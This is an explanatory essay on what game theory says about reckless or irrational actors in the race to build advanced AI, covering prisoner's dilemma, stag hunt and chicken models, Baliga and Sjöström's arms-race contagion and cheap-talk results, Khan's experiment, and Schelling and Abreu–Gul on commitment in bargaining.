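# Irrational and reckless actors in the race to build advanced AI: what game theory says

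## What counts as irrational or reckless, and the games used to study it

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions. Economists and military strategists have used it since the mid-twentieth century to analyse bargaining, arms races and nuclear deterrence. Over the past decade, researchers have also applied it to the competition between companies, and between states, to build the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI). Most of this work assumes that every player is rational in a narrow sense. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes a rational player as one that picks the course that best serves its own preferences, given what it expects the others to do.

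That assumption matters because a threat works only on someone who wants to avoid the punishment, and a developer that tolerates a danger its rivals find unacceptable may race when a model predicts restraint. From here on, "reckless" describes an actor that accepts, for whatever reason, a risk of catastrophe that most others in the same position would refuse. An irrational actor makes choices that do not follow from consistent aims and a reasonable reading of the evidence. The two overlap less than everyday speech suggests, since many reckless people reason well and some irrational people are timid.

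### Three games

A game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and payoffs, which are numbers measuring how good each outcome is for a player by that player's own standards. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player, given its beliefs, would gain by changing only its own choice. Roussel and colleagues illustrate this with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, and the theory doesn't predict which one they will choose. Players may also have private information, such as their own costs or aims, which the others can only estimate. For example, if one friend secretly wants to drink alone, the other will misjudge which shop that friend will choose.

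Now take two AI developers, Firm 1 and Firm 2. Each decides once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to race or to hold back and spend longer on safety. In the tables below Firm 1's payoff comes first. With these numbers the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma:

| Prisoner's dilemma | Firm 2 holds back | Firm 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Firm 1 races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

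If Firm 2 holds back, Firm 1 gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If Firm 2 races, Firm 1 gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. So Firm 1 races whatever it expects Firm 2 to do. Firm 2 reasons the same way, and they end up with 2 each when they could have had 3. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each firm would do better by breaking it.

Swapping the two highest payoffs, so that mutual restraint is worth more than winning alone, produces the stag hunt:

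| Stag hunt | Firm 2 holds back | Firm 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Firm 1 races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The name comes from a story, recounted in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), about two hunters. Either can catch a hare alone, but catching a stag, which is worth far more, takes both of them. Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium. Mutual racing is one too, since a firm that expects its rival to race gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. Each firm's choice therefore depends on how much it trusts the other to hold back. If Firm 1 thinks Firm 2 will race with probability q, holding back is worth 4(1 − q) on average and racing is worth 3(1 − q) + 2q. The two are equal at q = 1/3, so even a firm that prefers mutual restraint will race if it thinks the chance of its rival racing is greater than one in three.

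Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, looked for the same kind of tipping point in nuclear strategy. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), he defined the "critical risk" as the probability of an American attack at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between striking and waiting. If American missiles were easy to destroy on the ground, a Soviet first strike would gain a great deal and the critical risk would be low. Soviet leaders might then rationally attack on a highly ambiguous warning. Their conduct would look mad to Washington, but it would result from the vulnerability of American missiles.

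Going back to the prisoner's dilemma and swapping its two lowest payoffs gives chicken:

| Chicken | Firm 2 holds back | Firm 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 holds back | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Firm 1 races | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

Here two drivers speed towards each other. The one who swerves is humiliated, but if neither swerves both may die. The table has two stable outcomes. In each, one firm races and the other gives way, and each firm wants to be the one that races. Suspicion that the other firm will race now has the opposite effect, making a firm more inclined to give way. If Firm 1 thinks Firm 2 will race with probability q, holding back is worth 3(1 − q) + 2q to Firm 1 and racing is worth 4(1 − q), so Firm 1 gives way when q is above one in three.

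How a reckless rival affects a sensible opponent depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent would race anyway. In the stag hunt, a rival's reputation for recklessness pushes the opponent into a race that neither side wanted. In chicken, the same reputation makes the opponent back down, which makes it the only one of the three games where a firm gains by looking dangerous.

Researchers disagree about which game fits AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, pairs races for capability with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with chicken, and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race between states to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. They reason that the race itself would raise the risks of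 war between great powers and of losing control of the AI, and that states that put survival first should want to avoid both. Much of the disagreement is about how large those dangers are and how heavily a player weighs them.

### How much risk a rational player accepts

Suppose a developer can launch a powerful system or leave it alone. If all goes well the developer gains V. If the launch ends in disaster it loses L. Leaving the system alone is worth zero, and the probability of disaster is p. Launching is then worth (1 − p)V − pL on average, which is above zero whenever

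p < V / (V + L).

If a developer considers disaster 99 times as bad as success is good (V = 1, L = 99), it goes ahead only when the risk of disaster is below 1 percent. If it considers disaster just as bad as success is good (V = L), it goes ahead at any risk below 50 percent. The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to V, so multiplying both by a thousand doesn't change it.

Neither developer is irrational. Game theory requires players to choose coherently, but it doesn't specify what they should want. A patient who accepts a dangerous operation because the illness is worse has made a coherent choice. In *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, the political scientist Roseanne McManus (2019) applies this point to national leaders. An unusually high tolerance for risk is not irrational under the definition game theorists normally use, even when ordinary people would call it mad. *The Economics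 of Insanity* gives the examples of people who sky-dive and people who won't make a left turn in a car, and it is hard to say why either extreme is less rational than the middle. One can still object to a developer's values, particularly if L leaves out everyone else's losses, but that objection is moral, and proving to the developer that it has miscalculated will not answer it.

The formula also helps to show which game two rivals are playing. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay posted online in 2026, describes a race in which nothing happens if neither side builds. If one side builds, there is some chance that it loses control of its AI, which is a disaster for both. Otherwise the builder gains and its rival loses the same amount. A side therefore does better by building alone than it would if both held back only if the risk of disaster is below V/(V + L). The race is a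 prisoner's dilemma if the risk is below that threshold and a stag hunt if it is above. For a player who thinks disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. The essay cites public estimates that the risk is 10 percent or more from Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, and Elon Musk, founder of its competitor xAI.

However, V/(V + L) is the limit only for a player who can walk away and lose nothing. In the essay's model, a player who is sure that the other side will build does better by building too, at any risk short of certainty, because it faces the danger either way and building at least gives it a chance of winning. One reckless player is therefore enough to undermine restraint. At a risk of 10 percent, a side with V = L builds whatever the other does. A side with L = 99V would much prefer that nobody built, but if it knows it faces such an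 opponent, it builds too.

### Four explanations for the same conduct

A developer might continue working on a system even though most experts put the risk of disaster at 10 percent. Its rivals could see that it was continuing but not why.

An actor that proceeds despite a known risk of disaster may have unusual preferences. Suppose it values success at V = 1 and counts disaster as a loss of L = 1. With a 10 percent risk of disaster, its average gain from proceeding is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so it knowingly takes the risk. Better evidence about the danger will stop it only if that evidence raises its estimate of the risk above 50 percent. Changing the payoffs might also stop it, for instance by making it less lucrative to succeed first.

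A developer may also be as cautious as anyone but wrong about the facts. Suppose the developer with V = 1 and L = 99, which would refuse any risk above 1 percent, believes the risk is 0.5 percent when it is really 10 percent. It expects to gain 0.995 − 0.495 = 0.5 on average, but actually stands to lose 9. Evidence could stop this developer, and so could a regulator it trusted. It would count as irrational if it had ignored clear warnings, but not if it had honestly misjudged a risk that nobody can measure. There is room for honest disagreement about the risk. Roussel and colleagues cite survey data from more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

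A committed type is a possible opponent who takes the same action, such as building or refusing to concede, whatever the others do, promise or threaten. Fanaticism can produce such an opponent, and so can a calculated decision to give up one's own freedom of choice. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a lecture given in 1959, lists binding oneself irrevocably among the ways to make a costly threat believable. In a game of chicken, a driver can do this by throwing the steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other driver. The driver may be entirely rational when throwing it out but, rational or not, can no longer swerve afterwards.

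The last possibility is that a developer with ordinary fears pretends nothing could stop it, hoping that competitors will stand aside. Ellsberg treated appearing irrational and binding oneself as separate techniques, and distinguished both from actually being irrational, for which his example was Hitler. McManus explains that opponents have trouble with the distinction because they respond to what they believe about a leader, so a successful act draws the same response as real irrationality. However, the historical evidence that such acts succeed is weak. If competitors refuse to stand aside, a developer that was pretending will stop, while one that is committed will carry on.

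Some conduct fits none of these descriptions. McManus distinguishes leaders with extreme preferences, whose use of force is predictable once one knows what they want, from leaders who attack in a moment of anger without weighing the consequences. In 1960 Ellsberg allowed that the Soviets might act impulsively or erratically, or that a subordinate might act without authorisation, even if every calculation in Moscow favoured waiting. Modellers often replace such a player with a committed type that appears with some probability. This makes the mathematics manageable but represents an unpredictable person as single-minded.

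### RAND's model, in which everyone is rational

Two RAND mathematicians, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon use the game to describe the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. In their model, two identical countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives A, while the other receives B, the benefit of adopting its rival's invention. Countries that choose the same pace are equally likely to come first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability x,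 which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which stands for catastrophes such as losing control of the AI.

One country's expected payoffs are then as follows:

| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Accelerated | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Subtracting the top row from the bottom gives a country's gain from accelerating. The gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c if its rival keeps to the baseline pace, and (0.5 − x)(A − B) if its rival accelerates, because the country then loses c whether or not it accelerates too. As long as coming first is worth more than coming second, a country always does better to accelerate if its rival does. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c. If c is larger, mutual restraint becomes a second equilibrium and is better for both countries.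 That makes the game a stag hunt, though Abraham and colleagues use the broader term "coordination game".

With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, the dividing line is a shared cost of c = 20. At a cost of 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A country that accelerates alone expects 70, while each country expects 60 if both hold back and 50 if both race. At a cost of 30, accelerating alone yields only 50, so a country that trusts its rival to hold back prefers to do the same.

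Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unlikely here, because it would require something odd, such as the slower country being more likely to win. That conclusion depends on their assumption that c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, and they acknowledge that the game would change if the danger grew when the second country joined the race. Using the numbers above, suppose the first country to accelerate lowers both sides' payoffs by 10 and the second lowers them by another 30. A country facing a racing rival then gets 20 if it accelerates and 30 if it holds back, so the sensible reply is to give way, as in chicken.

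They also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Mutual restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely in any given round and the baseline pace brings large benefits in the meantime, because each country can then threaten to accelerate permanently if another accelerates even once. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because the game ends when AGI arrives.

Other authors have kept the players rational and changed the setting. Roussel and colleagues allow one state to be ahead, and find conditions in which the leader pauses for fear of catastrophe while the laggard races for a small chance of overtaking it. Both states consider catastrophe equally bad, so the laggard's apparent recklessness comes only from its position in the race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-maximising firms that continuously adjust their speed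 while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Racing is the stable pattern when the risk of disaster is low. In a middle range of risk, the firms may either race or match their pace to safety research, and at high risk only matching it is stable. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, but arrives at mutual sabotage.

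The RAND model assumes that both countries have the same information and the same view of the benefits and dangers. Neither country can therefore be wrong about the risk while the other is right, and neither is uncertain about what kind of opponent it faces. Abraham and colleagues list private information and differing perceptions, which make a rival hard to judge, among the complications for later work.

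## An arms race set off by fear of a few committed builders

Uncertainty about an opponent can start a race between two sides that would both rather avoid one. Baliga and Sjöström (2004) proved this in *Arms Races and Negotiations* for a stag hunt in which neither side knows how willing the other is to arm. They assume that nearly every possible opponent would hold back if it could trust its rival to do the same, but a small share are committed builders, who arm whatever the other side does. Under certain conditions, the small chance of facing a committed builder leads every side to arm, including those that find arming very costly.

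The idea predates the proof. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot first because he fears that the other is about to shoot, or that the other fears the same of him. The political scientist Robert Jervis later used the stag hunt to describe arms races. He argued in 1978 that they happen partly because leaders don't understand their situation, since reasonable leaders who knew they were in a stag hunt ought to be able to settle on restraint. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the players are fully rational and understand their situation, but they race anyway.

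### The payoffs

Two countries decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Building costs a country c. (In the RAND model, c was the loss from a shared catastrophe.) A country gains μ if it alone builds and loses d if only its rival builds.

| Payoff to one country | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Builds | −c | μ − c |
| Holds back | −d | 0 |

Each country knows its own c but can only estimate its rival's. The cost covers more than money. A leader who enjoys the prestige of a new weapon, or who needs the support of people who want it, has a low c, and a leader who would rather spend the money on reducing poverty has a high one. F(c) is the share of possible rivals whose cost is c or less. Baliga and Sjöström assume that the two countries' costs are independent, so a country can't infer anything about its rival's cost from its own. They also assume that even the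 highest possible cost is smaller than d, so every country would rather arm than be the only one without the weapons.

A country with c below μ is a committed builder, because it does better by building even if it is certain its rival won't. It need not be irrational, since the weapons may be cheap or popular there. Every other country prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome. If μ is small, committed builders are rare.

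Now suppose a country thinks its rival will build with probability p. Building is worth (1 − p)μ − c on average and holding back is worth −pd, so the country builds if

c < (1 − p)μ + pd.

Since d is larger than μ, the right-hand side grows with p, so a more frightened country will accept a higher cost to arm. The inequality also means that if a country with a given cost builds, every country with a lower cost builds too. Any equilibrium therefore has a cut-off cost, and countries below it build while countries above it hold back.

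### How the fear spreads

Baliga and Sjöström give no numerical example, so the figures here are invented. Let d = 10 and μ = 0.08, and suppose costs are spread evenly from 0 to 8. Then one percent of possible countries have a cost below 0.08, which makes them committed builders.

A country whose cost of building is 0.15 would hold back if it trusted its rival completely, but it knows there is a 1 percent chance that the rival is a committed builder. That chance makes building worthwhile at any cost up to 0.99 × 0.08 + 0.01 × 10, or about 0.18, so the country builds. So does every other country with a cost below 0.18, or 2.2 percent of them. Its rival can work this out and must now allow for a 2.2 percent chance of facing a builder. That raises the cut-off to 0.30 and the share of builders to 3.8 percent, and the same reasoning applies again.

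| Step of reasoning | Countries build if their cost is below | Share that builds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.18 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.30 | 3.8% |
| 5 | 0.64 | 8% |
| 10 | 2.53 | 32% |
| 12 | 4.07 | 51% |
| 14 | 6.44 | 80% |
| 15 | 8 (the maximum) | 100% |

Each increase in the cut-off is 1.24 times the one before, so the cut-off rises faster and faster until it covers everyone. Each country reasons through all of these steps before it makes its one decision. A country with a cost of 7 builds to protect itself from a rival that, 99 times out of 100, would have preferred peace. Its fear is still accurate, because the rival has gone through the same reasoning and is building too.

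This happens under Baliga and Sjöström's "multiplier condition", which requires that F(c)d ≥ c at every possible cost c. If every possible rival with a lower cost builds, a country with cost c loses F(c)d on average by holding back. It therefore builds too when that loss is at least c. Under the condition this is true at every cost, so no country is reluctant enough to stop the arming from spreading, and universal arming is the only equilibrium for any μ above zero. In the example F(c)d is 1.25c, so the condition holds. If μ were zero, there would be no committed builders, and an equilibrium in which nobody arms would exist.

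### What stops it

Contagion depends on how many countries are only slightly more reluctant than the committed builders. If d stays at 10 and the maximum cost at 8, but F(c) = (c/8)², low costs are rarer than before. Setting μ = 0.8 keeps the share of committed builders at 1 percent. The cut-off then rises from 0.80 to 0.89 to 0.91 and settles at about 0.92, where 1.3 percent of countries build. Universal arming is still an equilibrium, as in any stag hunt, but no longer the only one.

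A few committed countries would not start the contagion if the moderates were all alike. Suppose 1 percent of countries are committed and the other 99 percent all have an arming cost of 4. With the first example's values of d and μ, a 1 percent risk justifies arming only if the cost is 0.18 or less, so the moderates hold back if they expect other moderates to do so. Baliga and Sjöström make the same point about a 1997 model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, which has only "greedy" states and states that seek security. If the greedy states are rare enough, the security seekers have no reason to arm.

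Some countries might also refuse to arm under any circumstances. The original model excludes them by assuming that all costs are below d. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, drop that assumption and find that such committed doves halt the spiral. If costs range evenly from 0 to some maximum C above d, the only equilibrium has its cut-off at

μC / (C − (d − μ)).

With d = 10, C = 12 and μ = 0.12, 1 percent of countries are committed builders and one in six is a committed dove. The formula gives a cut-off of 0.68, so fewer than 6 percent of countries arm.

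Openness on one side is also enough. In the first example, everyone arms. But if one country's cost becomes public knowledge and is above 0.18, its rival knows that the country is willing to hold back when its only worry is the 1 percent of rivals who are committed builders. The rival has nothing to fear from it, and will hold back too unless it is one of that 1 percent. An equilibrium of near-total restraint then exists, and about 98 percent of possible countries have a cost high enough to produce it. The difficulty is making the cost public in a way that a committed builder couldn't imitate.

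### Who says what in cheap talk

Game theorists use "cheap talk" for statements that a speaker can make without sacrificing anything and that don't bind the speaker. An arms control treaty that no court can enforce is cheap talk. It is easy to doubt that such a treaty could help, because every country, including a committed builder, wants its rival to hold back. Every country should therefore claim peaceful intentions, and nobody should believe the claims. Baliga and Sjöström confirm part of this doubt. They show that if the more aggressive countries called themselves hawks and all the rest called themselves doves, the race would still be certain.

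They found a less obvious pattern that works, in which the most and the least aggressive countries say the same thing:

| Kind of country | What it says | What it then does |
|---|---|---|
| Very tough (lowest costs, including all committed builders) | "Dove" | Always builds |
| Fairly tough | "Hawk" | Holds back if the rival also said "hawk", otherwise builds |
| Normal (highest costs) | "Dove" | Holds back if the rival also said "dove", otherwise builds |

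The very tough countries lie because a rival that takes them for doves may leave itself unarmed. Normal countries tell the truth because calling themselves hawks would draw them into more races. Surprisingly, the fairly tough countries admit to being hawks. They most want to match whatever the rival does, and saying "hawk" guarantees this because either both sides then build or neither does. A fairly tough country that said "dove" and held back would risk being unarmed against an armed rival, and arming costs it too little to make that risk worthwhile. If it said "dove" and built, it would lose the chance of peace with other fairly tough countries.

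This stops the fear from spreading because the countries in the middle of the range, through which it would have spread, identify themselves. When both sides have said "dove", each knows that the other is either normal or very tough, and a normal country can hold back as long as very tough ones are rare.

Baliga and Sjöström prove that talk can bring the probability of restraint as close to 1 as one likes if committed builders are rare enough. Solving their equations for the first example, with 1 percent of countries committed, gives 14 percent very tough, 6 percent fairly tough and 80 percent normal. Without talk, both sides always build. With talk, neither side builds in about 65 percent of encounters, which still leaves a one-in-three chance that somebody does. Restraint rises to 86 percent when one country in a thousand is committed and 95 percent when one in ten thousand is.

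Normal countries are still deceived now and then under this peace. In the 1 percent case, a normal country with a cost of 5 has a 14 percent chance of meeting a very tough rival and losing 10. On average it still loses only 1.7, compared with 5 in the race. Baliga and Sjöström show that no cheap talk could remove this danger without bringing back the certain race, because a committed builder will never reveal itself. Being able to talk also doesn't guarantee peace. There is always an equilibrium in which each side ignores what the other says, and another in which talk works but peace results only about half the time.

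Baliga and Sjöström illustrate the three strategies with historical examples. Britain tried in 1912 to head off a naval race with Germany, and Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913. They describe this as sincere dovishness that met a hawkish reply. In 1935 Hitler accepted a limit on the German fleet of 35 percent of Britain's, with no intention of keeping to it. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire and later concluded successful arms control agreements with it. The examples fit the categories well, but they were chosen after the model was built, so they do little to test it.

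Talk has no such effect in a prisoner's dilemma, because a country would not change its plans if it learned its rival's. No country in that game values coordination enough to admit to being a hawk. Talk is also the wrong remedy if the danger comes from false alarms in a warning system, since the system may fail even when both sides know each other's aims.

### A test with 160 participants

In a doctoral thesis at the University of Birmingham, *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, Khan (2017) ran a simplified version of the game with 160 people. Each played once, for money, with an anonymous partner. The computer made about 10 percent of players low-cost, 40 percent medium-cost and 50 percent high-cost. Each player knew these shares and their own cost but not their partner's. To avoid loaded words, Khan called building "Option X" and holding back "Option Y".

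In the terms of the model, d was 11, μ was 5, and the low and medium costs were 3 and 5.1. The low-cost players were therefore committed builders. Khan set the high cost at 9 in some sessions, so that the multiplier condition failed, and at 8 in others, so that it was meant to hold. In half of the sessions, partners could also send each other free-form messages before deciding. Forty people played under each combination, and the numbers who built were as follows:

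| | No messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier condition fails | 22 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Multiplier condition holds | 26 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

Messages had a very large effect. The multiplier condition on its own had no statistically significant effect (p = 0.36), although in theory it should have led all 40 players to build. Khan suggests that people don't follow the chain of "they will think that I will think" as far as the theory requires. The choice of numbers may also have contributed. If the low-cost and medium-cost players all build, a high-cost player with a cost of 8 gets −5.5 on average whether they build (−8 + 0.5 × 5) or hold back (−0.5 × 11). The players whom the contagion was supposed to reach last therefore had almost no reason to build. Fear did matter in a simpler way, since players who expected their partner to build were much more likely to build themselves.

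The calm that followed the messages is also hard to attribute to Baliga and Sjöström's mechanism. With Khan's numbers, a medium-cost player who says "hawk" as the theory prescribes expects to lose about 3.1. The same player would expect to lose only 2.6 by saying "dove" and then building, and so has a reason to abandon the theory's pattern of true and false messages. If the announced shares held, each group of 40 contained four committed builders, yet only three people in each group with messages built anything. At least one committed builder therefore passed up a certain gain after exchanging messages with a stranger. The experiment is good evidence that conversation calms people in this game, but weaker evidence about governments or companies, which may feel less bound by a friendly message.

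### Chicken, and people who want a fight

In chicken, fear of a hawk makes moderates give way instead. The payoffs above have this effect when μ is larger than d, because the gain from building then shrinks as the rival becomes more likely to build. Baliga and Sjöström describe the resulting spiral in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*. Countries that are nearly doves give way for fear of meeting a hawk. This encourages countries that are nearly hawks to build, which leads others to give way.

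That paper is mainly about a third party who wants one country to be aggressive but can only make public statements or gestures. Baliga and Sjöström's example is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in Jerusalem in September 2000, which helped set off the second Palestinian uprising. They assume that this provocateur knows how reluctant his own country's leader is to be aggressive, but the rival country doesn't.

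In a stag hunt, the provocateur speaks up only when his leader is a moderate who would otherwise hold back but can be frightened into arming. The rival knows this, so when the provocateur speaks, it expects the leader to arm and arms too, unless it is a committed dove. The leader foresees this reaction and arms as well. The provocateur's silence also does harm, because the rival can infer from it that the leader is not one of these moderates. They would have held back without the provocateur, so the leaders the rival could still be facing are more dangerous on average. Whether the provocateur speaks or not, both countries are worse off than they would be without him.

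The leaders can't escape by agreeing to ignore the provocateur, because his statements contain real information about his own leader. A leader who lets a provocation pass may also look weak at home. In chicken, the provocateur is powerless, because a provocation that made the rival more aggressive would make his own leader back down, the opposite of what he wants. Khan tested the stag-hunt version with a third player who recommended an action. In some groups more people chose the aggressive option, but none of the differences were statistically significant.

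### What would have to be true of AI developers

In a contest between two AI companies or two states, the contagion can spread to every possible developer only if nearly all of them prefer mutual restraint to winning alone. Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence has this structure, known as a stag hunt. If Abraham and colleagues' condition for a prisoner's dilemma holds instead, both sides race even without fear. Even the most reluctant developer would also have to prefer joining the race to being left behind, since developers that would rather lose than build act as committed doves. Finally, there would have to be developers at every level of reluctance in between.

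The model requires each side to be unsure of the other's aims. Two companies that have employed each other's researchers and read each other's safety policies may know a fair amount about each other, and restraint could be possible if even one company's aims are well understood. The model better fits two governments running secret programmes.

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each country makes one irreversible choice without seeing what the other does. AI developers make many decisions over several years and can observe some of what their rivals release, buy and build. If a developer can notice that a rival has sped up and still catch up, falling behind briefly does little harm, so d is small. A single blind choice is a reasonable model of AI development only if a lead of a few months, gained in secret, could be decisive.

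The assumption that the two sides are independent is also questionable. Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, consider it natural when the players are uncertain about each other's attitudes to conflict, but not when they are fighting over a prize of uncertain value. AI developers face both kinds of uncertainty. They read much of the same evidence about what advanced AI would be worth and how dangerous it would be, so a developer that finds the evidence reassuring has reason to think its rival does too. In a stag hunt, this correlation makes the nearly committed developers more afraid of each other, but very strong correlation also reduces each side's doubt about the other, so the overall effect can go either way. Talk may also be less useful when information is correlated in this way. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*,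 cite a 2013 model by Acharya and Ramsay, with such correlation, in which talk might not defuse the tension.

According to the same 2019 paper, a rivalry over territory resembles a stag hunt when moving first brings a large advantage and conflict would cause small losses. It resembles chicken when conflict would cause large losses, because a side that is challenged would rather concede than fight. That reasoning assumes that conceding keeps a side safe. Baliga and Sjöström note that if an attack led to conflict automatically, a large first-mover advantage and very large losses could together produce a stag hunt. An AI catastrophe would be closer to the case of automatic conflict, since a developer that stands aside would still suffer from its rival's accident.

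That shared danger also changes the arithmetic of the contagion. In the 2004 model, countries differ in what arming costs them, and the cost is the same whether or not the rival arms. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that this is a real restriction. Reckless AI developers differ from cautious ones mainly in how much they fear a catastrophe, and that fear is a reason not to start a race but a much weaker reason not to join one. Suppose, as in the RAND model, that both sides suffer an expected loss s if either of them builds, and that building costs nothing else. A developer that thinks its rival will build with probability p then builds if

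s < μ + pd / (1 − p).

Let μ = 1 and let developers' values of s range evenly from 0 to 100, so that 1 percent are committed builders. If the loss from being left behind is d = 50, the spiral stops when about 2 percent of developers build, although all of them could still race if they all expected a race. The spiral draws in every developer only if d is above 81. A slight suspicion that the rival is reckless can therefore make a race certain only if developers dread being left behind almost as much as the most worried of them dread the catastrophe.

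## Bargaining with an opponent who may never give way

Two rivals who would both like to hold back can still end up arming because of a small chance that one of them is committed to it. In bargaining over a prize, a small chance that one side will never give way gives ordinary negotiators a reason to act as if they never will either. This kind of bargaining resembles a slow game of chicken, in which the players can wait, watch each other and change their minds.

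### The advantage of having no choice

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up freedom of choice. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller would take $16,000 rather than lose the sale. Both know that any price in between is better for each of them than no deal, so neither can convince the other that an offer is final. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000, including the forfeit, and the house is worth less than that to him. Once the seller has seen the bet, he can only sell for $16,000 or lose the sale.

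Genuine stubbornness works the same way. Schelling remarks that a man who threatens to stab himself on someone's porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. Weakness can also help. Union officials sometimes stir up their members before wage talks until the officials would lose their own positions if they accepted a low offer, so the employer faces negotiators who cannot compromise. Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he got the idea as a graduate student from reviews of a founding book of game theory, though he hadn't read the book itself. He then saw it used in the aid and military negotiations that followed the Second World War.

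The tactic can go wrong. If two people bargain by post and each signs a binding offer before the other's letter arrives, they may lose a deal that both wanted. The seller of the house might also pay the third person to cancel the bet. A commitment works only if the other side learns of it in time and believes it.

A threat is hardest to believe when carrying it out would destroy both sides. In 1960 Schelling proposed a way around this, which he called the threat that leaves something to chance. If one of two people in a rowing boat threatens to capsize it and drown them both, the other will not believe it. But if the first starts rocking the boat, it might capsize even if neither wants to drown, and the other can end the danger by giving way. Schelling thought nuclear powers did something similar in a crisis, sometimes without meaning to, because false alarms, panic and misread intentions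 become more likely as tension rises. He defined brinkmanship as deliberately creating a shared risk of war that one does not fully control.

How much risk the tactic requires depends on the opponent. A committed type won't give way at any level of risk. Any other opponent gives way once the risk exceeds the threshold V/(V + L), where V is now the gain from defying the threat and L the loss in a disaster. An opponent that cares little about disaster therefore holds out until the risk is high, and whoever uses the tactic has to face that risk too.

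### A contest of waiting

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, worked out what happens when each of two negotiators might never give way. The players are dividing a prize worth 1, and their demands, αi for player i and αj for player j, add up to more than 1. At any moment either player can concede and take what the other's demand leaves, so player i gets 1 − αj by conceding and αi if player j concedes first. Player i discounts the future at a rate ri. At a rate of 10 percent a year, a share that arrives a year late is worth about 10 percent less.

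Player i has probability zi of being a committed type, who will wait forever for αi. Otherwise player i is flexible and wants the best result it can get. (Abreu and Gul call the committed type irrational and the flexible type rational.) Both players know these probabilities, but neither knows which type its opponent is.

A flexible player hides its flexibility until it is ready to give in. Abreu and Gul build on a result by the economist Roger Myerson. If one player is known to be flexible while the other might be committed, and offers can follow each other quickly, the first player concedes almost immediately. It knows that its opponent, even if flexible, will keep pretending to be committed for as long as that helps. So each flexible player imitates a committed type, and bargaining becomes a contest over who can wait longer.

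Suppose player i considers waiting a little longer. Over a short time dt it loses ri(1 − αj)dt, because it puts off the share it could have had now. If player j concedes at a rate λj, there is also a probability λj dt that waiting wins player i an extra αi − (1 − αj). In equilibrium the loss and the gain are equal, which gives

λj = ri(1 − αj) / (αi + αj − 1).

If player j conceded faster than this rate, player i would always want to wait, and if player j conceded more slowly, player i would concede immediately. Flexible players therefore concede at unpredictable times, at the rate that leaves the opponent indifferent between waiting and conceding.

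Only flexible players ever concede, so each day of holding out makes a player look more likely to be committed. If player i has no chance of conceding at the very start, its opponent's belief that it is committed grows from zi to zi·e^(λi·t) after a time t. The belief reaches certainty at

Ti = −ln(zi) / λi.

The two players' reputations have to reach certainty at the same moment. Suppose player 1's got there first. A flexible player 2 would have nothing left to wait for and would concede on the spot. Player 1 could see this coming and would refuse to concede just beforehand, so player 2 would no longer have had a reason to wait. The player with the longer T has to close the gap at the beginning, by conceding immediately with some probability. If it doesn't concede, its opponent takes it more seriously and the two are level. Levin (2006), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, a set of lecture notes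 with the same title as the article they explain, gives the probability that the weaker player i concedes at once as

1 − zi·zj^(−λi/λj).

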